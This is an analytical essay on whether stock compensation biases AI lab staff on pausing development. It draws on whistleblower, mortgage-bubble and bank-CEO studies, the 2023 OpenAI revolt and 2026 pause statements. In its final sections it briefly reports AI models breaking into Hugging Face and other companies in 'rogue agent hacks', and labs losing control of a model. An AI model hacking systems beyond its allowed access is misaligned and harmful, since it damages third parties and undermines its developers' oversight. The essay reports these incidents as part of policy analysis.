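The most direct evidence that stock can keep ordinary employees quiet comes from companies accused of misleading investors. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied stock options granted to staff below the executive level. According to Columbia Business School's *Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), their sample covered 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. They compared these companies with every company in a large pay database that had no alleged violation.

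Posner (2016) gives the average size of the grants to ordinary staff, as a percentage of each company's outstanding shares:

| Companies and period | Options granted |
| --- | --- |
| Accused companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, from the start of the violation until its discovery | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after the violation became public | 1.67% |
| Control group | 1.62% |

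In a separate comparison among the accused companies, those where an employee blew the whistle had granted options equal to 1.37 percent of their shares during the violation, compared with 2.44 percent at those without a whistleblower. Employees' total option holdings were also lower at the companies with a whistleblower, at 3.47 percent of shares compared with 6.14 percent.

Call and colleagues suspect that managers used the options to discourage whistleblowing, but they acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial because they couldn't observe why anyone spoke up or stayed silent. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published response, calls the results intriguing but puzzling in several respects and asks for more research to rule out other explanations. Company size is one possible explanation, because large companies tend to grant options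 over a smaller percentage of their shares and have more employees who might report something.

On the other hand, *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains a respectable theory that employees who own stock should want to stop a fraud before it grows and ruins the company. But the paper also cites contrary findings, including work by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) in which unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing. That would make sense if holders who can sell at any time need the fraud to stay secret only until they sell.

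AI lab staff have more at stake than the employees in these companies did. Options held by Anthropic's staff alone come to about 10 percent of all its shares, compared with an average of 6.14 percent at the companies where nobody spoke up. But most of the accused companies' employees who knew about a violation presumably knew it was wrong, whereas an AI evaluator is usually making a forecast at the employer's request. The study therefore applies best to an employee who has already concluded that a model is dangerous and is deciding whether to tell anyone outside the company.

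Money is only one influence on the decision to speak up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that financial incentives played a part in 27 percent of its cases, although rewards were rarely available. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in more than 40 percent. Because everyone in these cases eventually spoke up, they can't show how many others stayed silent to protect their stock.

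Employees can also help a company look better without hiding anything. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western found that when ordinary staff received more options, companies did more to improve their reported earnings (*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). They did this through business decisions, such as giving customers overly generous credit or producing too much inventory, rather than by changing the accounts. The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price, and weaker at companies with more independent boards.

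An AI evaluator could understate a model's risk by running an easier test and reporting the result accurately. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises this concern about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Developers usually write the safety cases for their own models, and the paper regards this as motivated reasoning because the goal is to make the strongest possible argument for safety. A team trying to show that a model can't carry out cyberattacks might choose substitute tasks that are unlikely to reveal the ability. The paper argues from incentives and doesn't measure how often this happens. The same pressure would affect a team paid entirely in cash, though stock would add to it.

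### Sincere mistakes in mortgage finance

People can also misread evidence without meaning to deceive. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the file of a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident and assigned each student to one side. Students playing the plaintiff predicted that the judge would award about $14,500 more than students playing the defendant did, even though they could earn a bonus for predicting accurately. In a later version, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle when they knew their roles before reading the file, compared with 6 percent when they learned them afterwards.

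The stakes were tiny and the students had no reputation to protect, but being assigned a side still changed how they read the file. The order of events is unfavorable at AI labs, because evaluators know what stock they own before they see any test results. However, the experimenters told students to represent one party, whereas a lab hires evaluators to be impartial. The effect may also be weaker in people with professional training, or stronger in people with $10 million at stake.

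*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) uses decisions people made with their own money to test whether those who packaged and traded mortgages before the 2008 crisis had seen the crash coming. If so, they should have been careful with their own homes. The researchers picked 400 mid-level managers, mostly from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, and traced their property deals through public records. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practice real estate law.

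| | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases of a second or more expensive home in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold without a replacement in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Return on a modeled portfolio of homes and cash, 2000–2010 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 35.7% |

The mortgage managers bought more housing as the bubble grew. After adjusting for age, their returns were 4.5 percentage points worse than the analysts', and the gap with the lawyers was too small to be statistically reliable. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than managers who bought those securities, which fits poorly with the popular view that the sellers knew they were selling junk. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether people had hedged with other investments, but betting against house prices was difficult at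 the time.

So most of these managers probably believed in their own market. Their pay may have biased their beliefs, they may have picked up optimism from one another, or the crash may have been hard to foresee even for someone thinking clearly. Cheng and colleagues say their tests don't separate these explanations, but they conclude that changing pay alone, for example by giving staff more restricted stock, may not prevent the next crisis if workplaces encourage groupthink. This supports the view of the Anthropic employee who worries more about surroundings than about equity.

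Unlike the mortgage managers, many AI staff, including signers of the July 2026 statement, already say the danger is real. Owning stock hasn't stopped them from believing that AI in general could go badly. If it biases them, it probably affects their judgment on narrower questions, such as whether the next model is safe enough or whether the world is better off with their own company in the lead. A decision to pause would depend on those same questions.

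### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

Some economists would expect large stakes to improve judgment, because an owner has a strong incentive to find out about risks that could destroy the company. The chief executives of American banks before 2008 are a good test of this. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) uses full pay data for 95 of them. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held $35.6 million in stock and options, and the median holding was about eight times a year's pay.

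These stakes didn't protect the banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured how much each chief executive would gain, in dollars, from a 1 percent rise in the share price, and compared that with the bank's stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief executives had more to gain did worse, with returns 9.6 percentage points lower for a one standard deviation increase in the measure. The result weakens when ownership is measured as a percentage of the company, so it is better evidence that large stakes failed to help than that they did harm.

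The chief executives also lost money and, like the mortgage managers, seem to have sincerely misjudged the risks. More than three quarters reported no sales of their shares during the crisis. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million, though the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that these executives took risks they thought were good for shareholders and for themselves, and didn't foresee the outcome.

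*Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* contrasts this reading with a less charitable one, in which pay plans rewarded executives for taking excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. Executives' stock sales before the 2008 crisis lend the second reading some support. The Baseline Scenario's *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (2009) looks at ten executives whose companies collapsed in 2008. Over the preceding eight years, they each received, on average, $49 million in cash and sold $197 million of stock. Richard Fuld, the head of Lehman Brothers, sold $471 million of stock before losing the rest. Someone who has already made that much has less reason to be careful with what remains, even if they don't expect a crash.

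AI lab staff who have sold in tender offers are in a similar position, on a smaller scale. But a chief executive can choose a bank's whole strategy. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no link between performance and the stakes of the next four executives, and an individual evaluator has less power than any of them. The findings apply better to the leaders of AI companies, for whom a huge personal stake does not guarantee careful judgment, even about dangers that would wipe out the stake.

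### Evidence from AI companies

No published study seems to directly test whether stock changes how AI employees judge risk. The closest is *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. These developers were motivated to address risks that threatened the product's success, such as poor performance. They were less motivated when addressing a risk would raise costs or compete with product goals, or when they thought the risk was someone else's responsibility. We would expect this pattern if Scholl's argument is right, but deadlines, bosses and job descriptions could produce it without any stock.

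Opinion surveys also have trouble isolating the effect of stock. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and sorted them into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. A large gap between these groups wouldn't show that pay caused it, because people who worry less about AI are more likely to take a job building it. The whistleblower group AIWI has worked with Coventry University to develop a survey of AI company insiders on how companies manage risk. AIWI says it won't compare companies, which would rule out the simplest comparison between those that pay differently.

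Comparing employees within one company would also be tricky, because those with the most stock joined earliest and may have joined for different reasons. A lab could get around this by asking a random half of its staff to work out what their shares are worth, then showing everyone the same ambiguous test result and asking how dangerous the model seems. The other half would also know roughly what they own, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of the stock. But if the reminder alone made people rate the model as safer, the company would find it hard to keep saying that equity doesn't affect their judgment.

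## Whether equity can strengthen a call for a pause

Even if stock biases the people who own it, it may make them more persuasive when they call for a pause. A warning is easier to believe when it costs its author money, and colleagues may accept an expensive decision more readily from someone who shares the expense. Cash from past share sales also lets people resign or refuse work.

### Warnings that cost their author money

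In economics, a costly signal is an action that persuades others because someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to pay for it. Suppose a lab's leaders think 10 percent of new models are too dangerous to keep developing. An evaluator with no stock warns them about 90 percent of the dangerous models but also about 30 percent of the safe ones, because caution costs the evaluator nothing. An evaluator with $10 million in stock warns them about 60 percent of the dangerous models and only 5 percent of the safe ones. For every 1,000 models, the results are:

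| | Evaluator with no stock | Evaluator with $10 million in stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings about dangerous models | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Warnings about safe models | 270 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 25% | 57% |
| Chance of danger after no warning | 1.6% | 4.5% |

The odds of danger start at 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, a warning multiplies them by the ratio of the two warning rates, which is 3 for the evaluator with no stock and 12 for the stockholder.

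The stockholder's warnings are more believable because there are fewer of them, but some of the warnings the stockholder didn't give would have been correct. Leaders who stop whenever the risk exceeds 20 percent would do better with the evaluator who has no stock, if they can tolerate 225 more needless halts to catch 30 more dangerous models. If leaders instead stop only above 50 percent, they would always ignore that evaluator but would act on the stockholder's warnings, 60 of which are correct. The stockholder's warnings are therefore most useful at a company whose managers are hard to convince.

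A sacrifice is also better evidence of sincerity than of good judgment, because people who are honestly mistaken will accept the loss too. Suppose a quarter of warnings are correct, and two thirds of the false ones are honest mistakes. If owning stock deters all the insincere warnings and no others, the chance that a warning is correct rises only from 25 percent to 33 percent.

An employee who calls for a pause usually risks much less money than their holding suggests, because one employee's warning barely changes the chance of a pause. Even with $10 million in stock, the expected loss may be only a few thousand dollars, which would impress few listeners. If a pause would halve the share price, an evaluator with the same holding whose finding has a 30 percent chance of stopping the company would lose $1.5 million on average. Equity therefore adds much more credibility to a call for a pause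 from senior evaluators and executives than to one from ordinary engineers. An ordinary employee can make a convincing sacrifice only by giving up the stock itself, as Coxon did by resigning and as Kokotajlo expected to do when he refused OpenAI's exit terms.

Listeners also need to know what the speaker has at stake. Ordinary employees at a listed company do not publish their trades, so one who claims to be risking a fortune may have already sold most of their shares. Losing money is also a weaker signal from someone known to care little about it, although that indifference may itself make them more credible.

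Outsiders often hear the same warning differently, because many believe that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. A listener who thinks stockholders would talk about danger just as often whether or not it exists should learn nothing from their warnings, so the 10 percent should not change. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's decision to take equity said they might once have expected a stake to help with the public, but had seen this suspicion too often. They now thought that people speaking to outsiders should be as visibly free of financial interests as possible.

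The suspicion is reasonable about general statements that AI is dangerous, because they might attract investors. It makes little sense when employees ask their own company to stop alone, since that could cut the value of their shares by almost half. A call for a coordinated pause falls in between, because it would cost shareholders much less than stopping alone. But outsiders can't be expected to work through these differences each time a researcher gives an interview, and having no stake is much easier to explain.

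### Colleagues with the same shares

An evaluator who owns shares in the company can tell colleagues, "This is bad for my equity as well as yours." Those colleagues know what a pause would do to the share price because they own shares too. If a one-year pause by Anthropic alone cut the price by 44 percent, an employee with a $10 million holding would lose $4.4 million. Colleagues facing that loss might well resent an evaluator who recommended the pause but was paid only in cash and lost nothing.

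A reader of Adam Scholl's post against paying evaluators in equity made a broader version of this argument. If evaluators are ordinary employees with ordinary pay, colleagues will see them as part of the group and feel some loyalty to them, and the evaluators will be less likely to see themselves as members of a rival AI safety camp. The rest of the company is then more likely to respect an expensive decision they make.

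Scholl thought this was backwards. Ideally, an evaluator would estimate the risk objectively, and the company would take actions it had chosen in advance. A response that depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much they gave up suggests that the process is broken. The reader agreed but did not expect AI companies to have a sound process, and noted that choosing the right actions in advance is difficult even under good conditions. The reader still concluded that companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

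Anthropic moved further from Scholl's ideal in February 2026, when it removed its scaling policy's firm commitment to pause. A pause now depends more on its leaders' judgment, and therefore on whether an evaluator can persuade them.

A company stops a dangerous model only if an evaluator raises the alarm and the company acts on it, so the disagreement depends on which step fails. Suppose an evaluator with stock raises the alarm 60 percent of the time and the company listens 70 percent of the time, while an evaluator without stock raises it 90 percent of the time but the company listens only 40 percent of the time. The company would then stop 42 percent of dangerous models with the first evaluator and 36 percent with the second. If a better process made the company listen to either evaluator 70 percent of the time, it would stop 63 percent with the evaluator who has no stock. Shared equity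 can partly make up for a bad process, but fixing the process would help more.

These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured whether staff accept bad news more readily from a fellow shareholder. Loyalty could also make an evaluator less willing to give the bad news at all, since doing so would cost their friends $4.4 million each.

The stakes are not equal either. In the same 44 percent fall, an early employee with $100 million in stock would lose $44 million, while a recent hire with $300,000 in stock would lose $132,000. The early employee could fairly reply that the recent hire is risking far less. Colleagues could say the same to an evaluator who has already sold most of their shares, even if the evaluator once held as many as everyone else.

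### Money to resign or refuse work

Employees who can live on their savings don't depend on their employer for income, so they can resign, turn down work they think is dangerous, or fund their own research. This depends on cash they already have, because a pause or a market crash can wipe out most of the value of their stock.

Anthropic's staff are now close to having that much cash. An employee with $10 million in vested stock who sold $1 million of it on the first day would keep $600,000 after tax at 40 percent, enough to spend $120,000 a year for five years. Selling another $3.5 million after the 2026 results would raise the employee's after-tax total to $2.7 million, which would provide $108,000 a year for life at a 4 percent return.

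But if Anthropic paused just before that release and the price halved, their total after tax would be only $1.65 million, enough for $66,000 a year. The hope of financial independence is therefore another reason to delay a pause until after a sale. Many OpenAI staff probably became financially independent through the October 2025 tender offer.

High pay in cash would also give employees independence. If a large lab had paid a mid-level researcher's $850,000 a year entirely in cash in 2024, instead of two thirds in equity, the researcher would have received about $340,000 more in cash each year after tax, or nearly $1.4 million over four years. A pause couldn't have reduced that amount. Stock made many early Anthropic employees far richer than this, but people can afford to resign with much less than $100 million.

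Wealth may also take worried employees out of the decision, because they can afford to leave. Suppose four of a company's ten evaluators put the risk of a new model at 20 percent and the other six put it at 5 percent. The average is 11 percent, so a company that delays any model above 10 percent would delay this one. If the four leave, the average falls to 5 percent and the company goes ahead. Their replacements will probably have little cash and mostly unvested stock, which makes them less free to object than the four were.

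People who leave can still criticize the company publicly or fund outside research, and a resignation may alarm colleagues more than another internal memo would. But they no longer see test results or attend the meetings where managers decide how to respond. Financial independence helps the case for a pause most if employees use it to stay and risk dismissal by pushing for one, though retiring early is more appealing.

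### What staff votes could do about a pause

Although Anthropic employees bear risk through their shares, those shares give them very little formal power over a pause. Each ordinary (Class A) share carries one vote, but the founders' special share always carries more votes than all Class A shares combined. Zinner explains that shareholders elect three of the seven directors in the general vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four.

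Staff votes had little weight before the listing either. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that common stockholders elected two of the seven directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. The founders owned almost five times as many shares outright as staff and other insiders did.

Employees could have more influence, but only if the founders are deadlocked. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their share of the vote, it follows the split among Class A votes. Staff and other insiders own about 350 million shares outright, perhaps 3 or 4 percent of Class A, which excludes the nonvoting stock held by Amazon, Google and other partners. If every option and restricted stock unit became a Class A share, the group would have roughly a quarter of the class,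 which would be a large bloc in a close vote.

The founders' share also disappears once their joint company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Under that system, even a united workforce would need several years to replace the directors that shareholders elect.

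A shareholder vote would in any case be an indirect way to get a pause. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust and the shareholders choose directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and staff decide how to train and release Claude. Even the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management.

Employees' special voting stock, called Class E, carries votes only on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed an early report that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues, and Popular AI says they carry votes on specified protections. Employees lose these shares if they join a competitor, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

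In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so Class E could matter most in a conflict over it. If the trust chose directors who wanted to stop training, the founders could ask employees to help override it. Employees with large financial stakes would then decide whether to overrule trustees who are meant to have none. If they refused, they would protect the trust from founders who wanted to keep training. The vote therefore lets employees help block or defend a pause, but apparently not start one.

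Before the listing, a participant in an online discussion of the trust suggested giving small shareholders, such as current and former employees, more votes relative to large investors, hoping the small shareholders would balance safety against profit better. Their values may lead them to do so, but a typical employee depends financially on Anthropic's share price far more than Amazon does, because Amazon has an enormous business of its own.

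### Which employees the arguments fit

Selling shares makes an employee more independent but leaves them with less to sacrifice. The table, which excludes tax, compares four employees during a one-year pause by their company alone, again assuming a 44 percent fall in the share price.

| Employee | Loss from the pause | Stock lost by resigning | Cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent hire with $6 million unvested | $2.6 million | $6 million | $0 |
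| $10 million vested but locked up | $4.4 million | $0 | $0 |
| Sold half of $10 million | $2.2 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Sold all of $10 million | $0 | $0 | $10 million |

Colleagues and outsiders would both find the recent hire's resignation the most convincing sacrifice, but the hire has no savings to live on afterwards. If the hire stays and argues for a pause, colleagues may believe them, but the hire would lose the whole $6 million if the company dismissed them.

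Employees with locked-up shares are in the best position to persuade colleagues. They would keep the stock if they left, so they need not stay quiet for fear of losing it, and colleagues can see that the pause they are asking for would hurt them financially. But the public still sees them as shareholders in an AI company, and skeptics may suspect them of calling for a pause to promote the company.

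An employee who has sold all their stock can speak most freely and has the least to gain from exaggerating what AI can do. This makes them a better public advocate for a pause than a shareholder, but colleagues who still hold stock may point out that a pause would cost the seller nothing. Selling half is a compromise that leaves the employee with enough cash to resign and enough stock for colleagues to take the financial sacrifice of a pause seriously.

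## What staff who hold equity have done about slowing down

In July 2026, Anthropic's employees were three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign a public request for ways to slow AI development, although they probably had the most to lose financially. This is the opposite of what we would expect if owning stock made employees resist a slowdown. But the kind of slowdown they requested would cost shareholders little. OpenAI's employees overturned a decision by their board in 2023 by threatening to quit en masse, and no large group of lab employees is known to have used that threat to make its own company stop development.

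### The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The board gave way within days, and Altman returned.

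The employees had a financial reason to sign. Fortune (2023) put OpenAI's valuation that October at $86 billion, and a tender offer at about that price was pending when the board acted. Investors were unlikely to pay the same price for a company in chaos. This timing is the main evidence that money mattered, but it is circumstantial because it shows what the signers could have lost, not why they signed.

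Signing was also fairly safe. The employees said Microsoft had told them it would offer them all jobs, PYMNTS reported. Salesforce founder Marc Benioff publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined his company, according to Fortune (2023). But if the staff had left together, their OpenAI units would have lost most of their value, so the letter protected their wealth only if the board gave in.

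The signers gave other reasons. In their letter, quoted by the Sun Journal, they told the directors, "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI." Many also seem to have felt loyal to Altman and to one another. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director, signed too. He wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it and had never intended to harm the company. He presumably knew about the share sale when he voted, so the sale alone doesn't explain why he changed his mind three days later. Once most of the company had signed, refusing would have been conspicuous, so the last few hundred signatures are weak evidence of anyone's motives.

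The revolt showed that employees could force the company to change course when they acted together, but it can't tell us how they would vote on a pause, because the dispute was not about one. The board did not give a pause as its reason for dismissing Altman, and the staff demanded new directors, not faster development.

### What the 2026 signers asked for

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces stronger ones. The signers feared this could speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results.

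The signers wanted the option to slow down in case it became necessary. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stressed that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. The signers also wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

On the first day, 1,134 people signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved that evening, lists 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta, and 18 from smaller labs and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Of these signers, 267 were anonymous. Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

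To compare the companies, the table divides each company's first-day signatures by its headcount from the same day. The headcounts are Andrew Trask's figures from LinkedIn, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Signing rate | Typical stake in the employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% | Median of perhaps $7 million, with no public market yet |
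| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% | Large but unpublished, with occasional tender offers |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Alphabet stock, which staff can sell after it vests |
| Meta | 62 | — | — | Meta stock, which staff can sell after it vests |

Trask's own rates are slightly higher, at 9.8 percent for Anthropic and 3.3 percent for OpenAI, because he counted signatures later in the evening.

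LinkedIn headcounts are rough, since people forget to update their profiles when they leave. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed in November, which suggests the July figure is a little high. The Google rate is less reliable, because the signers include people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company, while the headcount is far too small to cover all of Google. The true rate is therefore below 1.9 percent, both for the group in the headcount and for Google as a whole. Trask gave no headcount for Meta, but Meta employs tens of thousands of people and its signers included staff from well outside AI research, so its rate must have been well under 1 percent.

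Employees' financial stakes are harder to compare than the signatures because OpenAI has published nothing similar to the median Anthropic holding. The $7 million figure is that holding at the listing price, scaled down to Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. Dividing each company's valuation by its headcount gives about $173 million per employee at Anthropic and $81 million at OpenAI. If staff owned a similar fraction of each company, the average Anthropic employee had about twice as much at stake. Some of Anthropic's staff had also chosen to keep stock they could have sold in the early 2026 tender offer.

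### Why the signing rates count against simple greed

Anthropic's staff signed most readily, followed by OpenAI's and then Google's. If employees mainly wanted to protect their money, the order should have been the reverse. Google's staff had much less to lose from a pause than those at the other two companies, while the wealth of Anthropic's staff depended on a single AI company that was preparing to go public.

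Earlier in 2026, 871 Google employees and about 100 people from OpenAI signed a statement backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Backlash After Pentagon AI Deal*. That is more than four times as many Google signatures as "Pacing the Frontier" received on its first day. Since so many Google employees signed the earlier statement, fear for their stock probably wasn't what kept more of them from signing in July.

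Some of the signers were also very rich, including Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders. If a one-year coordinated pause lowered the share price by 7 percent, a founder with $20 billion in stock would lose $1.4 billion. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains Claude's base models, also signed, although a pause would interrupt his own work. So did Joe Carlsmith, who had taken Anthropic stock while worrying openly that it might affect his judgment.

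### Why they do not rule out bias

Anthropic and OpenAI hire different people. Anthropic has long attracted researchers who worry about AI, and many of them would presumably sign such a statement whatever they owned. Suppose 25 percent of its staff would have signed if paid only in cash, but owning stock deterred three in five of them, leaving a signing rate of 10 percent. Suppose also that 5 percent of OpenAI's staff would have signed without stock, and that owning it deterred a third of them, leaving 3.3 percent. These invented numbers closely match the real signing rates, yet in this example stock has a much stronger effect at Anthropic, even though more of its staff signed.

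A fairer test would compare people within one company. Most signers gave their names, and many list their starting dates online, so a researcher could check whether Anthropic's early employees, who hold the most stock, signed more or less often than recent hires. Early employees may also have been more worried about AI when they joined, but everyone compared would have the same employer and leaders.

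Those leaders probably made a large difference. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, and in June the company had called for a coordinated way to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its wording. At Meta, the chief scientist signed, but on the same day chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web. A Meta engineer might reasonably have seen signing as a risk to their career, even if they had no concern about the share price.

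Signing also cost almost nothing in expected wealth. Suppose the statement raised the chance of a one-year coordinated pause by 5 percentage points, which seems generous. An employee with $7 million in stock would lose $490,000 in such a pause, so the statement would cost them $24,500 on average. Divided among 1,134 signatures, that is about $22 per signature. Even someone who cared a great deal about money could afford to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of how much the signer cared about it.

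The signers wanted tools for a coordinated pause, which would cost shareholders far less than stopping alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the leaders who signed didn't need Washington's help: "It is their company. They could just stop." Other critics suspected the large labs of seeking rules to keep smaller competitors out.

Sinofsky's objection is fair to a chief executive but less fair to the staff, many of whom believe that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. Saul Reynolds-Haertle, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote beside his signature, "We can't do this unless everyone does." An employee could say this to protect their stock, because it is true, or both. Readers can't tell which from the statement, because there are both financial and safety reasons to favor coordination.

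### How far the signers were willing to go

The wording let people with different views on slowing down sign the same text, as some signers' comments show. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and thought it might never be necessary. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

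Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, argued that the statement should have said society may need the option to "stop", not just to "buy time". thezvi agreed with him on the merits but thought the change would have lost many signatures.

In October 2025, Nobel laureates, former members of Congress and Prince Harry signed a public call to ban the development of superintelligence, but only two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic did, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on the day of its release. In an online discussion around the same time, a safety researcher at one of the labs said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for every lab to shut down, including their own.

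Stock may be one reason for this reluctance, but people in that discussion gave others. One person who worked on OpenAI's models opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and because computing power would pile up in the meantime, allowing a sudden leap when the pause ended. Another, who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable, supported a global moratorium lasting decades but thought their own work was probably still good on balance because it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence. They said they would probably quit if they thought many people at other labs felt the same way.

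Circumstances also differed between the two requests, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure how much employees dislike the word "stop". By July 2026, models had become much more capable, one had just broken into another company, and the signers' employers approved of the later statement. Some people who ignored the 2025 call might have signed it nine months later.

The 2026 signers also didn't attach any threat to their request. In 2023, 747 OpenAI employees threatened to resign over who ran the company. In 2026, when it had about 14 times as many staff, 330 signed a request to the government on the first day. A reader of thezvi's post argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, as the 2023 letter did, and that the 2026 letter was aimed at a government with little interest in the idea. Employees who believed that their own company should stop immediately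 could have threatened to resign, which had worked in 2023, but they didn't.

### How staff responded when the labs halted training

OpenAI's partial halt that summer is closer to a real test, because it affected work already under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when OpenAI published the post on August 18. The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

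Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it reported in late July.

Staff who spoke publicly reacted favorably to the halts. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, asked on X whether they were a success story for "Pacing the Frontier", and suggested that next time the labs should act before losing control of a model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate this sort of pacing across labs and countries. Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, told Axios in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that researchers inside the labs were seriously worried because the problem had turned out to be more widespread than they first thought.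 His account is secondhand, but it fits what the researchers were saying in public.

No public revolt like the one in 2023 followed the halts. Its absence is weak evidence that shareholders will accept a pause, because the halts cost them so little. OpenAI's halt was short and partial, and staff could still sell shares in that month's buyback. Employees who disliked the halt also had little reason to say so publicly just after their company's models had hacked someone.

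The halts may have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety or the company's mission. One of them, Joshua Achiam, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" weeks earlier. Axios doesn't give their reasons for leaving, which may have had nothing to do with the pace of development. Still, if Freedman is right, staff who can afford to leave gave the company a commercial reason to slow down.

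The slowdown didn't last long. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The company released Astra six days later. Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he also expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards.

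At a company meeting, Altman then also raised the idea of a voluntary pause that rival labs would join, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

That same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and two senior colleagues who stayed publicly supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees usually hold the most stock, so if Marks is right, owning it hasn't convinced them that AI is safe. But this was his impression, and senior employees also know more about the models. Marks said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

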